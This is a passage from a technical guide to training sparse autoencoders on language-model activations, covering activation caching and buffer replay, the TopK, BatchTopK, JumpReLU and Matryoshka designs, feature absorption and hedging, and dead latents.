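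The 26-minute run began with the activations already saved, but caching accounts for only part of its speed. On the same 16 GB GPU, an ordinary TopK SAE of the same width processed about 17,500 tokens per second from the cache, so the 300 million tokens would have taken it almost five hours. The Switch SAE was about ten times as fast and needed about 600 MB of data per second. Amazon's standard tools had not sustained more than 250 MB per second, so the developer wrote a parallel downloader that reached more than 1,000.

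### Gemma Scope's data pipeline

In 2024, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind faced the same problem on a much larger scale. They stored activations in 32-bit precision, which takes twice as much space as 16-bit. For the 9B model, with activations of length 3,584, 8 billion tokens took about 100 TiB at each place in each layer. The activations from all the places and layers in the 2B and 9B models took about 17 PiB (a PiB is 1,024 TiB). Longer runs, a 27B model and spare tokens brought the total to about 20 PiB.

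Reading activations from disk fast enough was harder than storing them. An SAE is a shallow network, so it finishes each training step quickly and then needs another batch. A batch of 4,096 activations from the 9B model takes up 59 MB. Eight of Google's TPUv3 chips could process that batch in 45 milliseconds for an SAE with 131,000 latents, so they needed 1.3 GB of data per second. Lieberum and colleagues say that a single SAE requires more than 1 GiB per second, and a sweep would multiply that requirement if every SAE read the disk separately.

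The team had the training jobs share servers instead. Each server read its own slice of the data and kept some batches in memory, and every job training an SAE on that layer requested batches from the same servers. The servers continually replaced their oldest batches with new ones. A slow or restarted job could miss some batches, so each job kept a record of what it had processed, and the servers could go through the data again for jobs that had fallen behind. SAEs in the same sweep were not necessarily trained on the same data in the same order, which the team accepted for the sake of speed.

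Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. At cloud prices, however, ten days of storage would cost more than regeneration. Storing one layer of the 9B model for that long would cost about $900 at $0.79 per terabyte per day. Regenerating the activations for a middle layer on A100s would cost about $200 at 40% of maximum speed, and about $800 at 10%. Google's result probably depends on owning cheap hard drives, and Lieberum and colleagues do say that the exact figures depend on the model and the infrastructure. The same ratio may not apply to a small team that rents its storage.

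The team saved activations partly because of money, and partly so that it could sweep sparsity separately from other settings and retrain an SAE whenever it wanted. The successor suite needed about 110 petabytes of storage (Google DeepMind, 2025), roughly five times as much as its predecessor. It covers more models, and some of its autoencoders read several layers at once, so McDougall and colleagues had to supply batches that grew in proportion to the number of layers.

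### Replaying a small buffer

Streaming and full caching both run the language model on every training token at least once. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) tested how many different activations an SAE needs if it can be trained on each one repeatedly.

A replayed buffer must hold some minimum number of distinct tokens, because an SAE cannot learn a latent for a feature that never occurs in its data. Suppose a feature occurs in one token out of ten million. If tokens were independent, a buffer of 5 million would miss the feature with probability (1 − 10⁻⁷)^5,000,000, or 61%, and a buffer of 40 million would miss it with probability 2%. Replaying the buffer would not change these odds. Tokens in a document are related, so this calculation is only a rough guide, and the required number has to come from experiments. Bricken and colleagues (2023)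 trained on 8 billion activations from a one-layer model, partly to recover rare features.

Koriagin and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 32 active latents on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, using web text. They ran all 96 combinations of four widths, three training lengths and eight buffer sizes. Buffers ranged from 1/128 of the training length, which the SAE went through 128 times, to the full length, with no repetition. SAEs with the same training length took the same number of steps regardless of buffer size, so differences between them came from the variety of the data. They measured explained variance on a million tokens from outside the training data.

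The smallest buffers clearly hurt results. In the runs of 128 million tokens, increasing the buffer from 1 million activations to the full 128 million raised explained variance from 58.0% to 63.9% with 16K latents, and from 58.7% to 66.1% with 32K. Most of the improvement came well before the buffer reached full size. The table lists the smallest buffer whose explained variance was within half a percentage point of the best result for the same width and training length. Replay divides the disk space needed by the number of passes.

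| Training tokens | Latents | Best explained variance | Smallest sufficient buffer | Passes | Buffer on disk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128M | 16K | 63.9% | 8M | 16 | 66 GB |
| 128M | 32K | 66.1% | 16M | 8 | 131 GB |
| 128M | 64K | 66.5% | 16M | 8 | 131 GB |
| 128M | 128K | 67.3% | 16M | 8 | 131 GB |
| 640M | 16K | 65.2% | 20M | 32 | 164 GB |
| 640M | 32K | 68.0% | 40M | 16 | 328 GB |
| 640M | 64K | 70.0% | 80M | 8 | 655 GB |
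| 640M | 128K | 71.1% | 80M | 8 | 655 GB |
| 1.28B | 16K | 65.3% | 20M | 64 | 164 GB |
| 1.28B | 32K | 68.1% | 40M | 32 | 328 GB |
| 1.28B | 64K | 70.3% | 80M | 16 | 655 GB |
| 1.28B | 128K | 72.0% | 160M | 8 | 1.3 TB |

In the longest runs, the required buffer doubled each time the width doubled, at about 1,200 activations per latent. For the three narrower widths, the buffer did not grow when training was extended from 640 million to 1.28 billion tokens. Storage needs therefore depend mainly on width once training is long enough. The 16K SAE also gained almost nothing from the longer training, while doubling its width added nearly three percentage points.

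The reductions in buffer size, which range from 8 to 64 times, are approximate because neighbouring sizes in the experiment mostly differed by a factor of two. Koriagin and colleagues report each threshold as a range from the smallest sufficient buffer to the next size up. Choosing the upper end to be cautious would reduce the buffer by a factor of 4 to 32 instead.

Replay saves compute as well, even for a single SAE. If U is the number of activations in the buffer, N the number of training tokens, and C_gen and C_SAE the costs per token of generating an activation and training on it, streaming takes

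N(C_gen + C_SAE) / (U·C_gen + N·C_SAE)

times as much compute as replay. In the runs of 1.28 billion tokens, the operation counts from the previous section give a ratio of 8.5 for 16K latents and 1.8 for 128K, because the SAE's own training step dominates at the larger width. Koriagin and colleagues did not measure running time, and slow disks could cancel much of this gain. A 164 GB buffer fits in the main memory of a large server, though, so the program would need to read it from disk only once.

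### How much a repeated activation is worth

Koriagin and colleagues summarised the results with a formula adapted from research on training language models on repeated text. Each activation in the buffer appears once and then repeats R = N/U − 1 times. The formula assumes that the benefit of repetition number r shrinks as e^(−r/R*), where R* is a constant that sets how quickly repetition loses value. Adding up the first pass and all the repetitions gives an effective number of activations:

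N_eff = U[1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))]

When R is much smaller than R*, this is close to N, so repeated activations are almost as good as new ones. When R is much larger, it approaches U(1 + R*), and further passes add almost nothing.

Wider SAEs tolerate less repetition. The best fit was R* = 103.3 × D^(−0.526), with the width D in thousands of latents, which gives about 24 for 16K latents, 16.7 for 32K and about 8 for 128K. In a 640-million-token run at 32K latents, a buffer of 40 million activations is repeated 15 times and is equivalent to about 436 million distinct activations. A buffer of 5 million is repeated 127 times and is equivalent to only about 88 million.

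The predicted explained variance is then

EV = 0.760 − 0.328 × D^(−0.486) − 0.440 × N_eff^(−0.477)

with N_eff in millions. One penalty shrinks as the SAE becomes wider, and the other as it sees more varied data. For the example at 32K latents, the formula predicts that the 40-million buffer loses 0.4 percentage points compared with no repetition, which is just inside the tolerance. A 20-million buffer would lose 0.9.

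The fit's typical error is 0.48 percentage points, about as large as the tolerance, so the formula is better for a first estimate than for a precise choice. It gave the same buffer size as the experiments in six of the twelve cases and the next larger size in the other six. When Koriagin and colleagues fitted it without the 640-million-token runs, it predicted the explained variance of those runs with a typical error of 0.31 points. When they fitted it without the widest SAEs, it predicted the explained variance of those SAEs well only at the longest training length.

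### Where the result holds

Explained variance also rose with buffer size and then levelled off at layers 5 and 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, and in TopK SAEs on three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, although the level differed. BatchTopK, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs with 32K latents all needed a buffer of 40 million activations for a run of 640 million tokens. The JumpReLU SAE had about 100 active latents per token instead of 32, so its higher explained variance does not show that it is a better design.

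A buffer of 40 million activations was again enough for Python code, but mathematical text needed 80 million. The required size also depends on how much loss a researcher will accept, as the runs of 640 million tokens show.

| Latents | Within 0.25 points of the best | Within 0.5 points | Within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16K | 40M | 20M | 20M |
| 32K | 80M | 40M | 20M |
| 64K | 80M | 80M | 40M |
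| 128K | 160M | 80M | 40M |

Koriagin and colleagues ran each setting in the main grid only once, so random variation between runs could move some of these thresholds, especially under the strictest tolerance. They also kept the number of active latents fixed at 32, so they did not test how the required buffer changes with it.

The team also ran SAEBench tests on 24 of the SAEs. Sparse probing scores, which measure how well a few latents can classify text, hardly changed with buffer size. Automated interpretability scores were high throughout, but SAEs with 32K and 64K latents came close to their best scores only at 160 million activations.

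In SAEs with 32K and 64K latents, feature absorption tended to get worse as the buffer grew, even while reconstruction improved. Absorption occurs when a latent for a general property, such as starting with S, fails to fire on some examples because a more specific latent fires instead. The changes beyond the recommended buffer sizes were small, but a researcher who cares about absorption has to measure it separately.

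Koriagin and colleagues recommend choosing the buffer size with a pilot sweep or the fitted formula. A pilot sweep makes sense before a large project, but for someone training one SAE it could easily use more compute than replay saves. A simpler choice is about 2,400 activations per latent, double the figure from the longest runs. In the runs of 640 million tokens, that was enough to meet the strictest tolerance at all four widths and on both mathematics and code. For an SAE with 16K latents on Llama-3.1-8B, it means storing about 40 million activations, or 0.33 TB.

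## Choosing an architecture: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka

An SAE is only useful if most of its latents are inactive on any given token, and SAE designs differ mainly in how they achieve this. At ordinary widths, the most common designs need similar compute for each training step. The choice of design has more effect on how many runs a researcher needs to reach the target L0, how long each run has to be, and what faults the trained latents have.

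### The L1 penalty

The classic design's L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the latent values, discourages large values as well as numerous ones. Take a single latent whose direction has length 1 and whose correct value is a. Training looks for the value f that minimises

(a − f)² + λf

and the answer is f = a − λ/2, or zero if a is below λ/2. With λ = 2, a latent that should have a value of 4 gets 3, the same error as the "French" latent had in the toy example. Researchers call this shrinkage. A ReLU encoder has the same difficulty even without the penalty, as Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues explain in *Jumping Ahead* (2024). It can silence a latent's weak, spurious responses only by lowering the encoder bias, which lowers the strong, correct responses by the same amount.

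The penalty also gives no direct control over L0, because no formula converts λ into a number of active latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used six L1 penalties between 0.012 and 0.060 to cover a range of sparsity, but set its BatchTopK SAEs directly to 80 or 160 active latents.

Good coefficients don't transfer well between models either. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) tuned the coefficient of JumpReLU, another penalty-based design, to reach L0 values near 16, 32 and 64. They needed 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 Small, but 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Gemma-2-2B. Going from about 64 active latents to 16 therefore took a fivefold increase on GPT-2 Small and a twentyfold increase on Gemma-2-2B.

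Trying several coefficients at once takes fairly little compute when the SAEs share one pass through the language model. But if none comes close enough to the target L0, a second round takes as much compute as the first, unless the researcher saved the activations. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial activations with known features, avoids the sweep with a controller that adjusts the coefficient during training until L0 reaches the target.

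### TopK and BatchTopK

A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty. Its encoder keeps the k largest latent values for each token and sets the rest to zero:

f(x) = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)

A researcher who wants a TopK SAE with an L0 of 50 sets k to 50. The activations it keeps do not shrink, because the loss does not penalize their size. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) applied TopK to language models and found that it also damaged the model's predictions less than other designs with the same L0 and reconstruction error. TopK does need an extra loss term to prevent dead latents.

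Having few active latents can also reduce the compute needed for training. The same paper introduced GPU code that skips the zeros. According to *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, this code speeds up every part of the training step except the encoder's forward pass, which must still compute all the latents to find the largest. The SAE's operations per token then fall from 12dM towards 2dM. On Gemma-2-2B, this would cut the total operations, including the language model's, by 15% at 16,384 latents and by a factor of 4.5 at a million.

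TopK gives every token the same number of latents, whether the token is a full stop or a technical term. BatchTopK lets the number vary between tokens by keeping the n × k largest values across a batch of n tokens. Suppose k is 2 and a batch contains two tokens, whose four latents have perpendicular directions of length 1. If keeping every latent would reconstruct both tokens exactly, the squared error is the sum of the squared discarded values.

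| | Latent values | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 9, 7, 6, 1 | 9, 7 | 9, 7, 6 |
| Token B | 4, 2, 1, 0 | 4, 2 | 4 |
| Average active latents | | 2 | 2 |
| Total squared error | | 38 | 6 |

BatchTopK moves one latent from token B, where it is worth little, to token A, where it is worth a lot.

BatchTopK's rule is awkward to use after training, because which of a token's latents are kept would depend on the other tokens in its batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore record the smallest value kept in each of many batches and use the average as a fixed threshold. If that average is 3.5, a later token with latent values of 8, 5, 3 and 1 keeps the first two, whatever else is in the batch. SAELens switches to a fixed threshold when it saves a BatchTopK SAE. With a fixed threshold, L0 can differ from k on text that is unlike the training data.

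Bussmann and colleagues found that in their BatchTopK SAEs, some tokens had a single active latent and others had more than 80. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. On Gemma-2-2B, it also had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every sparsity level, but it did less damage to the model's predictions than JumpReLU only at k = 16.

### JumpReLU

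JumpReLU separates the decision to activate a latent from the estimate of its value. Each latent has its own threshold θ, and

JumpReLU_θ(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

where z is the latent's value before the threshold. In the toy SAE, suppose every encoder bias is zero and every threshold is 2. The token (4, 1) gives z = (4, 1, −4, −1), so f(x) = (4, 0, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is (4, 0). The same single latent is active as before, but the squared error falls from 2 to 1 because its value no longer shrinks.

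Rajamanoharan and colleagues train this design with a penalty on the number of active latents rather than on their size:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

where ‖f(x)‖₀ is the number of nonzero latents. Keeping a latent of value z in the toy SAE avoids an error of z² and costs λ, so it is worth keeping when z is above √λ. With λ = 4, the best threshold is 2.

Ordinary training cannot find that threshold. Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how much the loss would change if a parameter moved slightly. Moving θ from 2 to 2.01 changes nothing for the token above, because none of its values lies between those two numbers. The loss for any one token stays flat as θ changes, except for sudden steps, so its gradient with respect to θ is zero almost everywhere.

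The average loss over many tokens does change smoothly. If p(θ) is the density of z at the threshold, raising θ by a tiny amount δ silences the latent on a fraction p(θ)δ of tokens. Each of them adds θ² to the error and saves λ, so the slope of the average loss is

(θ² − λ) p(θ)

This is negative when θ is below √λ, so training should raise the threshold, and positive when θ is above √λ. If the directions of active latents overlap, a term that depends on the other latents replaces θ², but the reasoning is the same.

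Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this slope with a straight-through estimator, which substitutes an invented derivative for the missing one. For the count of active latents, the substitute is

−1/ε if z is within ε/2 of θ, and 0 otherwise

and for the latent's value it is −θ/ε in the same window. The width of the window, ε, is the bandwidth. Only tokens inside the window affect the threshold, and their average contribution approximates the true slope.

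A narrow window makes the estimate noisy. Suppose a bandwidth of 0.001 catches four of the 4,096 tokens in an average batch. A bandwidth of 0.0001 would catch 0.4 on average, so about two batches in three would have no tokens in the window, and in the rest each token's contribution would be multiplied by 10,000. A bandwidth of 0.1 might catch 400 tokens and give a steady estimate, but the estimate would be biased because many of those tokens would be too far from the threshold for a small change in θ to affect them.

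Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that a bandwidth of 0.001 worked across models and layers after they scaled the activations to a mean squared length of 1. Bandwidths can be compared only after accounting for this scaling. Anthropic's later recipe uses a bandwidth of 2 but scales activations to an average length of √d, where d is the number of dimensions. For activations with as many dimensions as Gemma-2-2B's, that is equivalent to about 0.04 under the earlier scaling, roughly 40 times the original bandwidth.

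On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs with 131,000 latents reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK SAEs with the same L0. Five people judged 405 latents from 81 SAEs and found JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs about equally interpretable. Gated SAEs, an older remedy for shrinkage, decide separately which latents fire and how strongly. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. Such latents tend to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of the total.

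### Getting JumpReLU to train

These results came from runs of 8 billion tokens, far more than most newcomers would use. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a practitioner's LessWrong post, reports that in shorter runs with the original loss, L0 hardly falls, and raising the coefficient seems to have no effect until more than a billion tokens into training. This may be because the penalty acts only on the thresholds, through the few tokens inside each window, while the other weights learn only to reconstruct.

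SAELens gives similar advice, saying that the original loss needs more tuning than Anthropic's version and works best with at least 2 billion tokens. If L0 still isn't falling by the end of training, it suggests a larger bandwidth and perhaps a higher starting threshold. At the speed of Chanin's 12-hour runs on Gemma-2-2B, training on 2 billion tokens would take 16 hours on an H100 and cost about $44, nearly seven times the cost of 300 million. Bussmann and colleagues trained on only a billion tokens, so their comparison may understate how well JumpReLU can perform.

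A different penalty can remove the search for λ. McDougall and colleagues trained Gemma Scope 2 with a quadratic penalty centred on a chosen number of active latents, L0*:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(2/L0*)(‖f(x)‖₀ − L0*)²

The pressure on L0 is the derivative of the second term, 4λ(L0 − L0*)/L0*. If the target is 50, the pressure is 4λ at an L0 of 100, 2λ at 75 and zero at 50. Below 50 it changes sign and encourages more latents to fire. McDougall and colleagues say that the pressure at twice the target is roughly equal to that of the ordinary penalty, but by their formula it is four times as strong. A value of λ that works for one penalty may therefore not work for the other.

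Rajamanoharan and colleagues had already tested a similar penalty, λ(‖f(x)‖₀/L0* − 1)², on Gemma 2 9B. With λ fixed at 1, L0 ended close to its targets, and reconstruction was about as good as with the original loss. Either version still needs a bandwidth and a long enough training run. McDougall and colleagues increased λ gradually over the first 50,000 steps, or 205 million tokens at their batch size, which is about as many tokens as a low-budget SAE is trained on in total.

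Counting active latents also lets researchers penalise individual latents that fire too often. McDougall and colleagues added such a penalty, which eliminated all latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) changed the loss in another way, replacing the count with a smooth function:

λ Σ tanh(c · f_i · ‖d_i‖)

where f_i is a latent's value, ‖d_i‖ is the length of its direction, and c is 4. For a direction of length 1, a value of 0.1 costs 0.38λ, a value of 1 costs 0.999λ, and a value of 5 costs almost exactly λ. The penalty therefore pushes down weak latents but hardly shrinks strong ones. Anthropic also lets the straight-through estimate reach all the SAE's weights, and adds a small term for latents that don't fire, which it found very helpful against dead latents.

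The LessWrong post reports that this version trains much like an L1 SAE, in that changing the coefficient changes L0 and training doesn't need billions of tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, it also beat BatchTopK at classifying text from 16 latents when L0 was high. But it has more settings than the original, and researchers still have to find the coefficient that gives the L0 they want. Anthropic offered the recipe as a starting point and did not test each choice extensively.

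### Matryoshka training and feature absorption

All these designs encourage sparsity, which can damage latents for general ideas. Suppose an SAE has one latent for mammals and another for pigs, with perpendicular directions m and p of length 1. A token about a pig has the activation m + p, so both latents should fire. But the SAE can align the pig latent's direction with m + p and leave the mammal latent inactive, which still reconstructs the activation perfectly and uses only one latent.

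In feature absorption, a specific latent takes over from a general one, so a latent that a researcher has labeled "mammals" might unexpectedly miss pigs. Wider SAEs usually have more absorption because they have more of these specific latents. *A is for Absorption* (2024) found that tuning reduced absorption but did not remove it, and that no Gemma Scope SAE it tested could identify first letters as well as a simple supervised classifier.

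Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian nesting dolls, counter absorption by training several SAEs inside one another. A researcher chooses increasing widths, such as 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384, and the loss adds up the reconstruction errors at all of them:

L = ‖x − x̂_4096‖² + ‖x − x̂_8192‖² + ‖x − x̂_16384‖²

where x̂_m uses only the first m latents. Suppose the mammal latent is among the first 4,096 and the pig latent is not. If the mammal latent stays silent on a pig token, the first reconstruction is empty and has a squared error of 2. If it fires, the error is 1. The innermost level therefore gives the mammal latent a reason to fire on pigs, and general ideas tend to settle in the early latents.

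The usual version combines these nested losses with BatchTopK, so L0 is still easy to set. It adds two settings, the number of levels and their widths. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also tests drawing the widths at random for every batch.

According to SAELens, Matryoshka SAEs take longer to train because each step needs several forward passes. The encoder only has to run once, though, so the added work is in decoding. For the three widths above, decoding separately at each level takes 16.5dM operations per token instead of 12dM. On Gemma-2-2B, this adds about 7% to the total operations, including those of the language model. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Matryoshka training steps took about 1.25 times as long when using efficient code for sparse decoding.

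### Feature hedging

Matryoshka's nested losses can worsen a different fault, in which the SAE mixes related features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that an SAE with too few latents does this because a mixture reconstructs better on average than a single feature's direction.

Suppose a small SAE has a latent for mammals but none for pigs, and a fifth of the tokens about mammals are about pigs. Let m and p be the directions of the mammal and pig features. If the latent's direction is exactly m, it leaves an average squared error of 0.2 on the mammal tokens. The best single direction is proportional to m + 0.24p, which lowers the average error to 0.15. Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent SAE on artificial data with the same proportions, and its latent contained about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first. A stronger L1 penalty did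 not help, because the second feature never appears without the first, so mixing it in doesn't make the latent fire more often.

Absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity and gets worse as an SAE becomes wider, whereas hedging comes from the reconstruction loss and gets worse as the SAE becomes narrower. Changing the width therefore can't eliminate both problems.

To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. If the old latents had been hedging, their directions should shift as the new latents take over part of what they encoded. On Gemma-2-2B, the shift was largest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, and at 65,536 latents it was still above the level expected by chance. BatchTopK SAEs hedged more than L1 SAEs.

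The inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE are in effect narrow SAEs, so they are especially prone to hedging. The SAELens documentation advises caution with very narrow inner levels, but the innermost level in its example has 4,096 latents. Chanin and colleagues found severe hedging at that width. They improved the balance between hedging and absorption by weighting the levels differently in the loss, but this adds another setting to tune and didn't eliminate either fault. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that Matryoshka training also doesn't guarantee that two runs will find the same important features.

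### Designs that change the compute bill

A Switch SAE divides its latents among N small TopK SAEs, called experts. A router, a small classifier trained with the experts, computes a probability for each expert and sends the activation to the most probable one. The SAE multiplies that expert's output by its probability so that the router receives a gradient.

The router might send most tokens to a few experts, so the design adds a loss proportional to N Σ f_i P_i, where N is the number of experts, f_i is the share of tokens sent to expert i, and P_i is the average probability that the router gives it. With four experts, this expression equals 1 if they share the tokens equally and 4 if one expert takes everything.

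On GPT-2 Small, Switch SAEs often matched the reconstruction error of TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the compute. They needed more latents to do so, because several experts had to learn the same feature. Between 5% and 10% of their latents were near duplicates of another latent, while a TopK SAE had almost none. Switch SAEs also worked less well on MLP and attention outputs than on the residual stream.

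The tenfold saving applies only to the SAE's own operations. With 16,384 latents on Gemma-2-2B, these use 18% of the compute, so cutting them tenfold saves about a sixth of the total. Switch SAEs make more sense at very large widths or with cached activations, as in the 26-minute run on GPT-2 Small.

Matching-pursuit SAEs use more compute because they choose latents one at a time. The encoder picks the latent that best matches the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on the remainder until little is left or it reaches a limit. An ordinary encoder compares the activation with all the latents once, while matching pursuit needs about 50 rounds of comparisons to choose 50 latents. SAELens says this can easily make training and later use 10 to 100 times slower, and recommends limiting the number of rounds.

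*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduced matching-pursuit SAEs to study features that ordinary SAEs miss, such as those arranged in hierarchies, and did not present them as a better general design. In *SynthSAEBench*, they explained the most variance of the five designs tested, but their latents matched the known features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs explained less variance, but their latents matched the known features better. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs performed about equally.

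### How the designs compare

In SAEBench, the largest comparison of designs, Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs: L1, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka BatchTopK and p-annealing, which changes the shape of the penalty during training. Each SAE had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and was trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. They aimed for six L0 values between 20 and 640, though the designs with a penalty could miss their targets.

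At L0 values below 100, the architectures had a clear order on the standard trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, with BatchTopK first, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and L1. Most of these differences were small at L0 values between 100 and 500. The JumpReLU SAEs were trained on only a quarter of the tokens that SAELens recommends for the original loss, so longer runs might have improved their ranking.

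The ranking changed on tests closer to practical use. At L0 values between 40 and 200, Matryoshka was best on five of the eight measures. It had the least absorption, and its individual latents were the best at detecting chosen concepts. It also did best on three tests of whether a researcher can change one concept without disturbing others. In one, the researcher tries to make the language model place Paris in Japan but still associate it with the French language. In another, the researcher switches off a few latents to try to stop a profession classifier from relying on gender.

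Better sparsity and reconstruction do not reliably mean better practical results. Matryoshka is one example, and the older designs provide another. Gated SAEs preserved the language model's predictions better than p-annealing SAEs, but p-annealing SAEs consistently had less absorption. Even L1 SAEs, the worst at reconstruction, had the best scores for detecting concepts with a single latent when they had 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200.

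Wider SAEs generally reconstructed better and had more interpretable latents, but most designs became worse at keeping concepts separate as they got wider. In the test with professions and gender, only Matryoshka generally improved with width.

Matryoshka's advantage has limits. It did not appear in the professions test on the smaller model, Pythia-160M, perhaps because that model represents such concepts weakly. The absorption scores come from first-letter tests. Shi and colleagues note that experiments on board games, where researchers know the true features, did not show a difference between Matryoshka and other designs. Other methods also did better than SAEs on several SAEBench tasks.

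Karvonen and colleagues tested TopK and L1 SAEs with 16,000 latents at several points during training and found that most of the improvement in many scores came in the first 50 million tokens, a tenth of the full run. A researcher with a small budget can therefore use short runs to compare settings for these designs, but short runs would be misleading for the original JumpReLU loss. They also found that no single L0 was best for every task and suggest 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise.

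SAELens now classes L1, TopK and Gated SAEs as legacy designs and recommends BatchTopK or JumpReLU for most uses. BatchTopK is easier to start with because one run gives roughly the target L0. Matryoshka SAEs have more settings to choose, which is justified when a project depends on clean latents for general concepts.

| Design | Settings to tune | Extra cost | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Penalty coefficient | Trial runs to reach a wanted L0 | Shrinks latent values; weak reconstruction |
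| TopK | k | Partial sort at each step; extra loss against dead latents | Same number of latents for every token |
| BatchTopK | k | As for TopK, plus estimating a threshold for later use | One threshold shared by all latents |
| JumpReLU, original loss | Coefficient, bandwidth, starting threshold | Ideally 2 billion tokens or more, plus trial runs | L0 may hardly fall in short runs; learned thresholds can fail with low-precision optimiser state |
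| JumpReLU, quadratic penalty | Target L0, bandwidth, penalty strength | Long warm-up in Gemma Scope 2 | Still depends on a suitable bandwidth |
| JumpReLU, tanh penalty | Coefficient, tanh scale, bandwidth, term for silent latents | Trial runs, but shorter ones | More settings; no direct control of L0 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | k, number and widths of levels, possibly their weights | Steps about 1.25 times as long in one test | Hedging in narrow inner levels; weaker reconstruction |
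| Switch | k, number of experts, strength of load balancing | Saves SAE compute, but needs more latents for the same error | Duplicate latents; weaker on MLP and attention outputs |
| Matching pursuit | Stopping threshold, maximum rounds | Often 10 to 100 times slower in training and use | Good reconstruction can hide poor latents |

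## Dead latents and hyperparameter sweeps

Researchers rarely keep the first SAE they train. Many of its latents may never fire, and nobody knows in advance which learning rate, width or L0 suits a particular model and layer. A team that needs one SAE may therefore pay for dozens of training runs.

### What counts as dead

A latent is dead if it hasn't fired on any token in a chosen window. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a window of 10 million tokens in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, while *SynthSAEBench* uses 1 million. Other researchers set a minimum firing rate instead. Barez and colleagues suggest 0.01% of tokens, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) uses the same figure.

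These choices affect how many latents are counted as dead. If a latent fires on a fraction p of tokens, and tokens are independent, the probability that it does not fire on any of N tokens is (1 − p)^N, or roughly e^(−pN).

| How often the latent fires | Chance of counting as dead over 1M tokens | Chance of counting as dead over 10M tokens | Dead under the 0.01% rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 20,000 tokens | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Yes |
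| Once in a million tokens | 37% | 0.005% | Yes |
| Once in 10 million tokens | 90% | 37% | Yes |

The latent in the top row fires about 500 times in 10 million tokens and could easily represent something real but rare. *SynthSAEBench* found that many of the "dead" latents in its sparsest SAEs did fire occasionally, but too rarely to be detected in its window. The share of latents counted as dead depends on the window, so it is hard to compare across papers.

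If 30% of an SAE's 16,384 latents are dead, the researcher is left with about 11,500 working ones. On Gemma-2-2B, the dead latents use 30% of the SAE's operations but only about 5% of the run's total, because the language model takes most of the compute. With a million latents, 30% of them dead, the waste would be 28% of the total. Deleting dead latents after training makes the file smaller without changing the SAE's output, but doesn't recover the compute used to train them.

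### How latents die

SAEs are trained with gradients, and an inactive latent gets none. The gradient for its decoder column is proportional to the latent's value, which is zero. The gradient for its encoder row passes through ReLU, which is flat for negative inputs, so it is also zero. In the toy SAE, if the "date" latent's encoder bias fell from −1 to −10, no token with a date component below 10 would activate it. The reconstructions would be worse without it, but the loss would provide no gradient to raise the bias again.

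In a TopK SAE, a latent can also be dead despite having a positive value on many tokens. If it never ranks among the k largest, the SAE always sets it to zero.

Many latents are dead before training begins, according to Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*. With identical settings, they found almost no dead latents on GPT-2 and 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins. The difference comes from the average activation, μ. A latent with encoder row w receives

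w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The first term is the same for every token. Suppose one coordinate of the activations is always about 1,000 and the others vary by about 1. A weight of +0.01 on that coordinate adds about 10 to the latent's input on every token, so the latent always fires, while a weight of −0.01 subtracts about 10, so the latent never fires.

Simon and colleagues measure the problem with γ, the length of μ divided by the size of the variation around it. At the start of training, they predict that the share of latents which ReLU always silences is

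Φ(−C/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C depends on how many tokens the researcher checks. With γ = 5, the formula gives 20% after 100,000 tokens and 15% after 10 million, so the window matters here too. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ predicted the ranking of dead shares well, with a rank correlation of 0.82 for deaths through ReLU and 0.89 for deaths through TopK.

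Training can revive these latents if the decoder bias learns the average activation, but the bias moves slowly. In artificial data with γ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps. The remedy is to start the bias at the centre of the activations and subtract it before encoding. On a middle layer of ESM3, a protein model, this cut the share of dead latents from about 75% to nearly zero. A centred SAE with 2,048 latents also captured 100 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 latents captured 73.

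Most newcomers work on language models, where the risk of dead latents is smaller. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents at a middle layer of every language model they tried. Still, centring takes almost no compute, and γ is easy to calculate before paying for a run.

### Four remedies

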